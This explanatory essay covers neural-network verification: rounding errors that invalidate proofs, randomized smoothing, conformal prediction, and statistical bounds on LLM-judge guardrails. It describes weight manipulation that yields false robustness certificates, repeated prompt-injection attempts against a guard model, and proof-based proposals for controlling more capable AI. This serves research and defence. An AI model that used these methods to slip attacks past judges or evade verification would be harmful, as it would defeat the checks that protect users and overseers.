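Rounding to the nearest available number, which is the usual setting, gives the same two results. Rounding up would change the first to 2. Precision also matters, since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision (32 bits) but 1 in double precision.

A neuron adds up many products, often hundreds. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

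Rounding can also make a true property false without any change of order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output:

SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (|*x*| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as *x* increases. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 when *x* is 15 but 0.93749994 when *x* is about 15.000003, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A proof that the function never decreases would be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the program.

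### When proved bounds miss the computed output

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. When the computer can't represent a bound exactly, they round a lower bound down and an upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues asked whether the interval also contains the result that the deployed network computes.

Suppose the verifier bounds the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ by subtracting first. It gets 0, adds 1, and returns an interval that contains only 1, the exact answer. If the deployed network adds first, it gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also adds first, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ for the lower bound and up to 2⁵³ + 2 for the upper bound, then subtracts 2⁵³ from both. The resulting interval, from 0 to 2, contains both the exact answer and the network's.

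Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same fixed order of operations at the same precision. They also proved that if the machine may use any order, there are always inputs and orders for which the output falls outside the bounds. The same is true of bound propagation with lines or zonotopes, because it reduces to much the same interval calculation for a simple sum. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would then describe the mathematical network more precisely, not the deployed one.

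A verifier can't try every order, because there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. It only needs the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but simple rules such as "add the largest numbers first" don't always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard, like a closely related problem.

A cruder solution is to widen the interval enough to cover every order. By a standard result in numerical analysis, if the computer rounds to nearest and nothing overflows, the computed sum of *n* numbers differs from the exact one by at most about

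(*n* − 1) × *u* × (sum of their absolute values)

where *u* is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the three numbers in the example this comes to about 4, so the interval would run from −3 to 5. That contains every possible result but is much wider than necessary, and wider bounds prove fewer properties. The formula also doesn't cover libraries that replace the sum with a different calculation, such as a Fourier transform.

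Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed some behavior that depended on where the network ran. They designed their test networks to expose such failures, so the result shows that these failures are possible, not that they are common in ordinary networks.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for one fast kind of robustness certificate. It uses the margin, the lead of the winning label's score over a rival's, and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If

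margin > *L* × ε

for every rival, no input within distance ε can get a different label. With a margin of 3, an *L* of 8 and an ε of 0.3, for instance, the margin can fall by at most 2.4, so the label is safe.

Earlier researchers had built a certifier of this kind, formally proved it correct and made it calculate with exact fractions. The proof assumed that the network also ran in exact arithmetic. That assumption could have been harmless, because *L* usually overstates how fast the margin can fall, and the excess might have absorbed the rounding errors.

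The proof doesn't always hold for the network as it runs. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that were close enough for the certificate to apply but received different labels from the network in single precision. The search stopped after finding 30 pairs for each of three image classifiers. But the certificates that failed covered distances of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, while the usual values of ε for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

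Murray then tested ordinary images at the usual values of ε and found no false certificates. This is reassuring for anyone who trained their own network, but it depends on the rounding errors being small, which the certifier never checks. Someone who controls the weights can make the errors large. Murray altered the three networks to magnify rounding errors without changing the certifier's calculations. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, the search found 204 false certificates (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%).

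A larger *L* can't fix this. However close two inputs are, rounding can still move the output by some fixed amount, so no constant limits the change per unit of distance. Murray instead keeps the *L* of the mathematical network and separately bounds how far rounding can shift the output anywhere within ε of the input. In outline, if rounding can change the margin by at most *d*, it is enough that

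margin > *L* × ε + 2*d*

because rounding may have raised the margin at the original input and lowered it at the other one.

The proof has several conditions:

- The network is feed-forward, meaning that each layer passes its results only to the next.
- Its activation functions, such as ReLU, act on each number separately, give 0 for an input of 0, have a Lipschitz constant and involve no rounding. This excludes sigmoid and tanh.
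- The machine rounds to nearest and keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. An extension covers machines that do replace them, but its proof isn't machine-checked.
- No calculation overflows, meaning that no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Murray derives conditions that guarantee this.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. It loses few certifications on most of the networks tested. The largest loss was on CIFAR-10 images, but most of it was recovered by measuring the network's rounding errors in advance against a double-precision run. ERAN, another tool that allows for floating-point execution, was far less successful in single precision. The standard version of its GPU method could certify almost nothing on four of five image classifiers because its allowance for rounding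 was too large.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the mathematical proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it, and Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main statements. But a separate Python program issues the certificates, and no one has proved that it follows the theory.

### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers analyse a program's source code, including how it rounds, so in principle their proofs are much closer to the deployed network. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program had one property to check, and the researchers already knew that 450 of these properties hold and 462 don't. For some of the simplest programs, they had established this by trying every possible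 32-bit input.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, a high error rate for tools meant to provide certainty. Results varied widely between tools.

The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, which supplies functions such as exponentials. When Manino and colleagues gave them explicit code for those functions, the results hardly improved. The tools used their developers' settings from a 2024 competition, and there has been some progress since. Most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released, but the current version has had a more moderate effect.

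Software verifiers have a harder task than the tools in the neural-network competition. They have to track a program's memory use as well as its rounding, and the C standard leaves the exact results of many mathematical functions to each implementation. A proof about C code also doesn't cover errors introduced by the compiler or faults in the processor.

### Remedies and what they leave to trust

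A fixed-point network stores its numbers as whole numbers with an agreed scale, so 1.234 might be stored as 1,234 with a scale of one thousandth. Unlike floating-point addition, adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Multiplication still involves rounding, but the error has a known limit, and Szász and colleagues suggest that this could make verification sound in practice. But converting a trained network to fixed point changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the converted network. The proof also has to rule out overflow, and users still have to trust the compiler and the hardware.

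Another option is to keep floating point but fix the order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and have the verifier follow them exactly. The bounds are then sound if the machine does what the verifier assumes. A new library version, a different processor or a compiler that rearranges sums to save time could break that assumption. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine how a program will do the arithmetic. Two programs that run the same ONNX file may therefore need different proofs.

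Neither remedy protects against bugs in the verifier. To guard against those, a verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check. Researchers have published several methods for doing this since 2022, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal of the competition.

The earlier proof by hand that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds 1.5 is close to a checkable form. It splits the inputs at zero and shows that *y* ≤ 1 in each case, which contradicts the *y* > 1.5 that a counterexample would need. For a larger network, the proof would list many more cases and, for each one, the multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right, which it can do with exact fractions. It doesn't have to repeat the search that found the proof, so it can be a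 much simpler program than the verifier.

Users then have to trust the checker and the code that turns the network and the property into inequalities, but not the verifier. Developers can also prove the checker correct in Rocq or Lean, which shifts the trust to the proof assistant's core, any unproved assumptions, and the compiler and hardware used to run the checker.

Machine-checked proofs can also catch slips in the underlying theory. Manino and colleagues found one in an influential proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One of the proof's conditions should have forced each input to be close to 0 or 1, but it also holds for every value in between. They replaced it with a condition that works.

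A checked proof may still hold only for the network computed in exact arithmetic. The certifier that Murray tested had been formally proved correct, but it issued false certificates because that proof applied only to networks without rounding. To cover the deployed network, the inequalities or the theorem must account for rounding.

Preprocessing needs separate attention whichever remedy a developer chooses. Before an image reaches the network, other code typically resizes it, rescales the pixel values and converts them to the right number format. A proof that starts from the network's input doesn't cover these steps. Manino and colleagues cite a type-conversion error in other software that led to the loss of a $370 million rocket in flight.

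## What do statistical guarantees about a network promise?

Proofs about large networks are hard to get, and they may not hold once the network runs on real hardware. Statistical methods give a weaker guarantee, with an upper limit, δ, on the chance that it is wrong.

That chance comes from different sources in the two best-known methods. Randomized smoothing generates its own random noise, so it controls the randomness completely. Conformal prediction relies on a random sample of real data, so its guarantee also depends on whether later data resemble the sample.

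### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If *f* is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier *g* is

*g*(*x*) = the label that *f*(*x* + noise) is most likely to give

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

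A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much. Let *p* now stand for the winning label's share of the vote. If the image moves by a distance *r*, that share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. No other label can win while this share is above one half, so the prediction can't change within the radius

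*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, the winning label would still have at least 75% of the vote. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.64 therefore allows a change of 163 brightness steps out of 255 in one pixel, or 16 steps in each of 100 pixels.

The proof assumes nothing about *f*, so the method works on networks far too large for a formal verifier. But nobody can calculate *p* exactly for such a network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on its share. They used this bound in place of *p* in the formula. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the bound is about 0.9 when δ is 0.001. If the bound isn't above one half, the program issues no certificate. Certifying each photograph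 from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

A certificate covers every image within the radius, as a proof would, but there is a chance of up to 0.1% that unlucky noise samples made the radius too large. It guarantees only that the label stays the same within that radius, so the label may still be wrong.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius is at most 2.5σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images, and right and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ at 1, it was right on 44%, and right and certified at a radius of 3 on 12%.

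A program must estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, which adds another chance of error. With 100 copies and a δ of 0.001, the program declined to name a label for 12% of images. An attacker can raise that share by altering images, even within the certified radius, until the top two labels are nearly tied.

### Stronger and cheaper certificates

Many recent systems clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on especially severe cases of this mismatch improved its certificates.

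The best noise level, σ, also varies between images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, and reports gains of about 9% to 17% on ImageNet, depending on the radius. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

Other researchers have tried to cut the number of noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) uses a learned model, a "surrogate estimator" of the radius, to predict the result of the sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduced the number of runs of the network per image from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 choose the label and one decides whether to certify it. At a radius of 0.14, this certified 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker. On average, at most 5% of future images will be approved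 despite a change of label, but there is no guarantee for any particular image.

Smoothing is no longer the only way to certify classifiers of large images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built ImageNet classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This allows Lipschitz certificates like those in Murray's tests, which need no sampling or δ. However, the network must be specially designed, and the certificates must still account for rounding.

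Text is harder because adding a little noise to a word has no obvious meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both images and text, but only against changes to the image.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage from an image classifier and has 99 labeled images that played no part in its training. The procedure is as follows:

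1. Score each image by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* images, this is number (1 − δ)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. For an image to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 60% for cat, 25% for fox and 10% for dog, the set contains "cat" and "fox".

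The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 images are equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets.

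Coverage is an average over inputs. If nine in ten images are taken by day, coverage of 95% by day and 45% by night still averages 90%. Coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration images, the true coverage for a given sample typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. Suppose a stricter threshold never adds errors. The developer picks the loosest threshold at which

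(errors in the calibration data + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the permitted error rate

With 199 examples and a limit of 5%, the method allows nine errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a version that also accounts for an attacker's changes to the new image.

Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, the verification tool NNV used conformal prediction for networks too large for its other methods. A guarantee about inputs drawn at random from a set can hold even if a small part of the set contains counterexamples, and an attacker would look for those counterexamples.

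### Adding up the chances of failure

If 1,000 smoothing certificates each fail with probability at most 0.001, we should expect at most one failure on average. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know what share of predictions are robust. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for bounding that share. With a score of 49% on 500 test images, the true share among those images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

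Someone who needs all 1,000 certificates to hold faces a greater risk. If each fails independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. By the union bound, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the individual chances, so a δ of one in a million for each certificate keeps the total at or below 0.001.

Smoothing can meet the stricter δ with surprisingly little loss of radius or extra computation. In the example with 90,300 votes out of 100,000, the radius falls only from 0.641 to 0.637. If all the copies agree, keeping the same radius takes twice as many copies.

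The union bound doesn't require independence. Sun and colleagues rely on this when they combine a certificate for the choice of σ with one for the label. Each certificate may fail with probability at most δ/2, so the probability that either fails is at most δ, even if both use the same noise.

We can't budget errors this way with learned judges. Each judge's error rate is only an estimate, and running the judge more often doesn't make that rate a thousand times smaller. For the earlier series of five judges with an α of 30% each, we can't safely set a limit below 30% unless we know how their errors overlap.

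### Bounds on what a language model does

Researchers can treat a language model as a black box, sample its behavior and calculate a confidence interval, as they would for a checker's error rate. The interval applies only to the distribution they sampled from.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on α, the share of attacks that a judge misses. The judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to block attacks and allow harmless requests. The simpler of the paper's two methods uses training data to write 20 candidate sets of instructions. It tests all 20 on separate examples, keeps those whose upper confidence bound on α is below the limit, and picks the one that allows the most harmless requests.

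Testing 20 candidates creates up to 20 chances for a bad one to pass by luck. The researchers therefore divide the permitted failure probability of 10% by 20, giving each candidate 0.5%. If the limit on missed attacks is also 10%, a candidate that misses none in testing would need 22 attack examples to pass if it were the only one tested. With the correction for 20 candidates, it needs 51.

The guarantee assumes that the test examples and future requests are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. The table shows results on new test data for GPT-5.4 mini with the second method, which keeps rewriting the instructions during the search. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in otherwise harmless documents, while Deepset contains direct attacks.

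| Permitted share of missed attacks | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless inputs allowed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

The original instructions missed 38% of the attacks in BIPIA and allowed 93% of the harmless inputs. Whenever either method issued a certificate, the share of missed attacks on the test data was within the limit. The simpler method certified nothing in 4 of 12 settings.

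These limits are far looser than a δ of 0.001. Under a 10% limit, up to one attack in ten can get through even when the certificate is right, and there is also a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also compared certificates with results on tasks such as producing structured data. The permitted failure probability was 20%, and 3 of 89 certificates were wrong.

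Other studies bound how often a model misbehaves. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and sampling from it. They report with 95% confidence that the small model Qwen-3 4B reveals private email information at least 24% of the time on one set of adversarial prompts. Someone who disagrees with the choice of prompts can change the program and run it again.

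Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, consider a single prompt, to which a model may give many answers. If no sampled answer is harmful, the confidence interval for the probability of harm starts at zero, so sampling can't show that the model ever gives a harmful answer. Their method searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum, even if the search misses some harmful answers. *BEAVER* (2025) combines bounds that are certain for each prompt with a confidence interval over 300 sampled prompts.

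The guarantee still depends on how harmful answers are identified. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of banned words, a person or a trained classifier. A classifier's errors carry over into the bound. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models with imperfect judges, warns that any bias in human labels does too.

### What breaks the guarantee

The most common problem is a change in the inputs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that state their confidence and hand off a question when that confidence is too low. It set thresholds on ARC, a set of science questions, to keep the error rate on answered questions below 20%, then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, and the worst got about half of the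 questions it answered wrong.

A smoothing certificate for one image doesn't have this weakness, because the certifier generates the noise itself. But the share of images that smoothing can certify may fall when the distribution of images changes.

A bound on missed attacks describes one attempt per attack, but a real attacker can keep trying variations. Jawad and colleagues tested this on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the judge's instructions came from two ordinary optimization methods, about 80% of attacks got through, within 40 attempts for one method and 100 for the other. With instructions certified at a 10% bound, no more than 7% got through within 100 attempts. The judge had missed 2% of single attempts with these instructions, so if repeated attempts were independent, 87% of attacks would have got through. Here correlated verdicts helped the defender, because the judge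 mostly kept blocking variations of attacks it had already blocked. But this result was measured against one kind of attacker, and the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

Developers can also break a guarantee by reusing the calibration data. Suppose an unsafe set of instructions has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. If a developer tries 20 such sets and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Dividing the permitted failure probability by 20 solves this if all 20 sets are fixed in advance. It isn't enough if the developer looks at each result before writing the next set, because the instructions can gradually become tailored to the examples in the test.

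Jawad and colleagues' second method generates new candidates in response to results, so it limits the information the search receives. The search first calculates a bound on missed attacks from its training data, and a separate procedure compares this with the bound from the protected examples. If the training bound is more conservative, the search receives only a pass result. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure, and the procedure deducts from a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the search must stop, and any further certificates require new labeled examples.

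## Who checks that the right property was proved?

A statistical guarantee applies only to inputs like those in the sample it was based on. A proof doesn't need a sample, but it covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The difference between that property and what people want is called the specification gap.

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its camera system never misses a pedestrian. The required output is easy to specify, since the system must report a pedestrian. But the set of inputs has to contain every image that shows one, and nobody knows how to define that set by pixel values. A precise definition that a computer could apply would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the carmaker would no longer need a neural network. The property "the answer is harmless" is even harder to define, because people disagree about which answers are harmless.

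### What small pixel changes leave out

Robustness proofs replace "every image that looks the same" with "every image in which no pixel changes by more than ε". The second condition is precise, and if ε is small enough, people can't see the difference, so the label should stay the same. But it excludes most of the changes that occur in camera images. If a photograph of a black-and-white sign shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edges of the letters change by up to 255 brightness steps. The traffic-sign benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe allows changes of at most 15 steps, so no proof in the benchmark would cover the shifted photograph, even though a person would see no difference.

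One network in the same benchmark was trained on German road signs and correctly classifies 96% of German test images, but 88% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese images of the same types of sign. A proof about small changes to a German image wouldn't have revealed this loss of accuracy under ordinary variation.

Another benchmark, closer to the pedestrian example, uses a small version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. Its property holds if, under every allowed pixel change, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this property and still report objects that aren't there.

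### When the specification contains a trained model

Some benchmarks in the competition describe more realistic changes, but they rely on trained networks to do so.

In the cGAN benchmark, an image generator draws the view from a car, given five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property is that when the five numbers stay within small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

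The proof therefore covers a range of scenes instead of near copies of one photograph, but only scenes that the generator can produce. It also doesn't establish that the distances are right. If the generator draws a vehicle at 15 metres when the input specifies 20, and the second network estimates 20 from that image, the property still holds. Matching mistakes are plausible because developers train the two networks together. A related benchmark, for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, represents all changes in the environment with two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. A proof on this benchmark covers fog or a wet runway only if some pair of those numbers makes the generator draw it.

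The distribution-shift benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognizes a handwritten digit when the digit is slanted. One network computes a typical slant for the image, and a second generates the digit with every slant within a fixed distance of that one. The classifier must label all the resulting images correctly. The first two networks serve only to define "realistic slant", and nobody has proved that they define it well.

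In safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, learned models help define "same meaning". Vicuna, a language model, wrote some of the paraphrases, and another model, Sentence-BERT, produced the lists of numbers that determine the box for each sentence. The box may leave out new paraphrases, but it is worse if it includes a sentence with a different meaning. The proof then guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong, because every point in the box must receive the same label.

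Developers have to measure whether such a specification matches reality. They could collect new paraphrases of a sentence, count how many fall inside its box and calculate an upper limit on the share that fall outside. The combined claim is then a statistical guarantee, although part of it rests on an exact proof.

### Errors in formal statements

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a question into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,300 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's conditions contradicted one another, so that anything could be proved from them.

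Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. Half of the 398 proven faults are also the same error in one collection, ProverBench, which declared 199 statements in a way that made Lean accept them without proof. An AI system could have "proved" such a statement by citing it.

Faulty statements can make a system's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 unprovable statements, and the provers solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were too easy because they left out part of the original problem, and scores fell when people repaired them. The AI system Aristotle solved a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

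A language model can compare a formal statement with the original problem, but then the checker is again a learned model. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would have to read about four warnings for each real error. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to measure how many errors they miss.

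In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect a complete system. Their pipeline, mentioned earlier, translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them in Lean.

| Checker | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted (β) | α if half of all answers were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% | 16% |
| Language-model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% | 31% |

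The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. The pipeline is better than the judge at rejecting wrong answers, but its α is far above the near-zero rate that people expect of a proof checker. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation.

Famous theorems are the easiest case because their statements are short. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. When Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in September 2026, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians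 can still be confident in the result because they need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, and proof checkers can check the rest.

### What AI-written proofs change

Computer programs rarely have such short specifications, and until recently proving anything about them took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the proofs are about the compiled code and that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing project.

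RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. One of the bugs this uncovered was in an image decoder. Ordinary tests had missed it for years because it appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

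Proving clearly takes much less effort than it did. But choosing what to prove was unusually easy in this project, because almost any program should avoid crashing. A decompression library that never crashed would satisfy that property even if it returned the wrong data. The guarantees also cover only single-threaded programs running on RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment.

A proof may also not cover all the code that a program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use.

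None of this work verifies a trained network, for which the property to prove is harder to choose. A classifier can label a pedestrian as a shadow without crashing or misusing memory. That label is wrong only because of what was on the road, which the code doesn't describe.

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the proof checker will reject it. But no comparable program rejects a valid proof of the wrong statement. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

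One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much a good statement helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in older versions of four programs. Each bug broke a rule the code should have followed. In one condition the model had to work out the rule from the code, and in the other the researchers supplied it.

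| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with a language model's help | 0 | 1 |

The informal proofs were written arguments that were not checked by machine. The researchers also knew the bugs when they chose the rules, so each rule hinted at where to look. Nobody has that hint for an undiscovered bug, so the experiment probably overstates how much a specification written in advance would help. But models are getting better at inferring the rules. In code review without the rules, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, although some newer models had memorized many of the older bugs in training.

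In some tasks, software can generate the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof. A tool generated the definition of a correct translation for each statement, and AI models completed 97% of the translations with proofs. This works because the translations can be compared with the original text. A correct translation would reproduce any mistake in the original.

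New software has no original program to be checked against. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents study a program, write its specification and then prove theorems about it. On three real programs, the system produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs show that some of the theorems were worth stating, but important ones could still be missing, however many were proved. Errors can also be correlated. If the same model writes a program and its specification, it may misunderstand the task in the same way both times, and the proof will still succeed.

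### Could powerful AI systems come with proofs?

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Tests may not reveal what such a system will do, but even the most capable system can't do what is mathematically impossible. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a much simpler program can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend these guarantees to hardware, so that machines would enforce the proved requirements.

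Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

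The guarantee can be a limit on probability instead of a certainty:

chance of violating the specification, according to the world model ≤ δ

For the carmaker, the specification could now be "the car does not hit anyone", which is much closer to what people want than a condition on pixels. But the world model has to describe how pedestrians move, how brakes behave and how a street turns into a camera image. By the union bound, the real chance of a violation is at most δ plus the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If δ is one in a million and the chance of such an error is 1%, the real chance of a violation could be about 1%.

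World models can also contain learned parts. In the competition's benchmark on whether a controller keeps a drone stable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof of stability therefore applies to a drone that moves as this network predicts.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that formal verification can deal with the most serious threats. Proofs apply to models of the world, and nobody can model accurately enough how an engineered virus, for instance, would affect cells, bodies and societies. Even with a perfect model, predictions require initial conditions that people can't measure precisely. A guarantee about a physical device also stops applying if someone tampers with the device, so inspectors would have to check it repeatedly.

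A proof can partly answer the objection about initial conditions by covering a range of starting states, as a robustness proof covers a range of pixel values. Nobody then has to measure the starting state exactly. But the range usually grows as the prediction extends further ahead. If it doubles every minute, an uncertainty of one centimetre exceeds ten metres after ten minutes. This answer is therefore most convincing for systems that can measure their surroundings again every fraction of a second.

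A model can also be cautious instead of accurate. For example, a model of pedestrians can assume that anyone may run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second, rather than predict what each person will do. A proof based on that assumption holds for nearly everyone, but a car that drove by it could hardly move along a busy street. It is also hard to find a similar limit for other human behavior. A proof that a chatbot will never talk someone into a harmful act would need a model of what people can be persuaded to do, and persuasion has no equivalent of a top running speed.

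Another reply is to compare the world model's predictions with events as they happen and switch to a safe backup when the two differ. This requires a backup and enough time to use it. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an AI system can't take back dangerous information it has already given someone.

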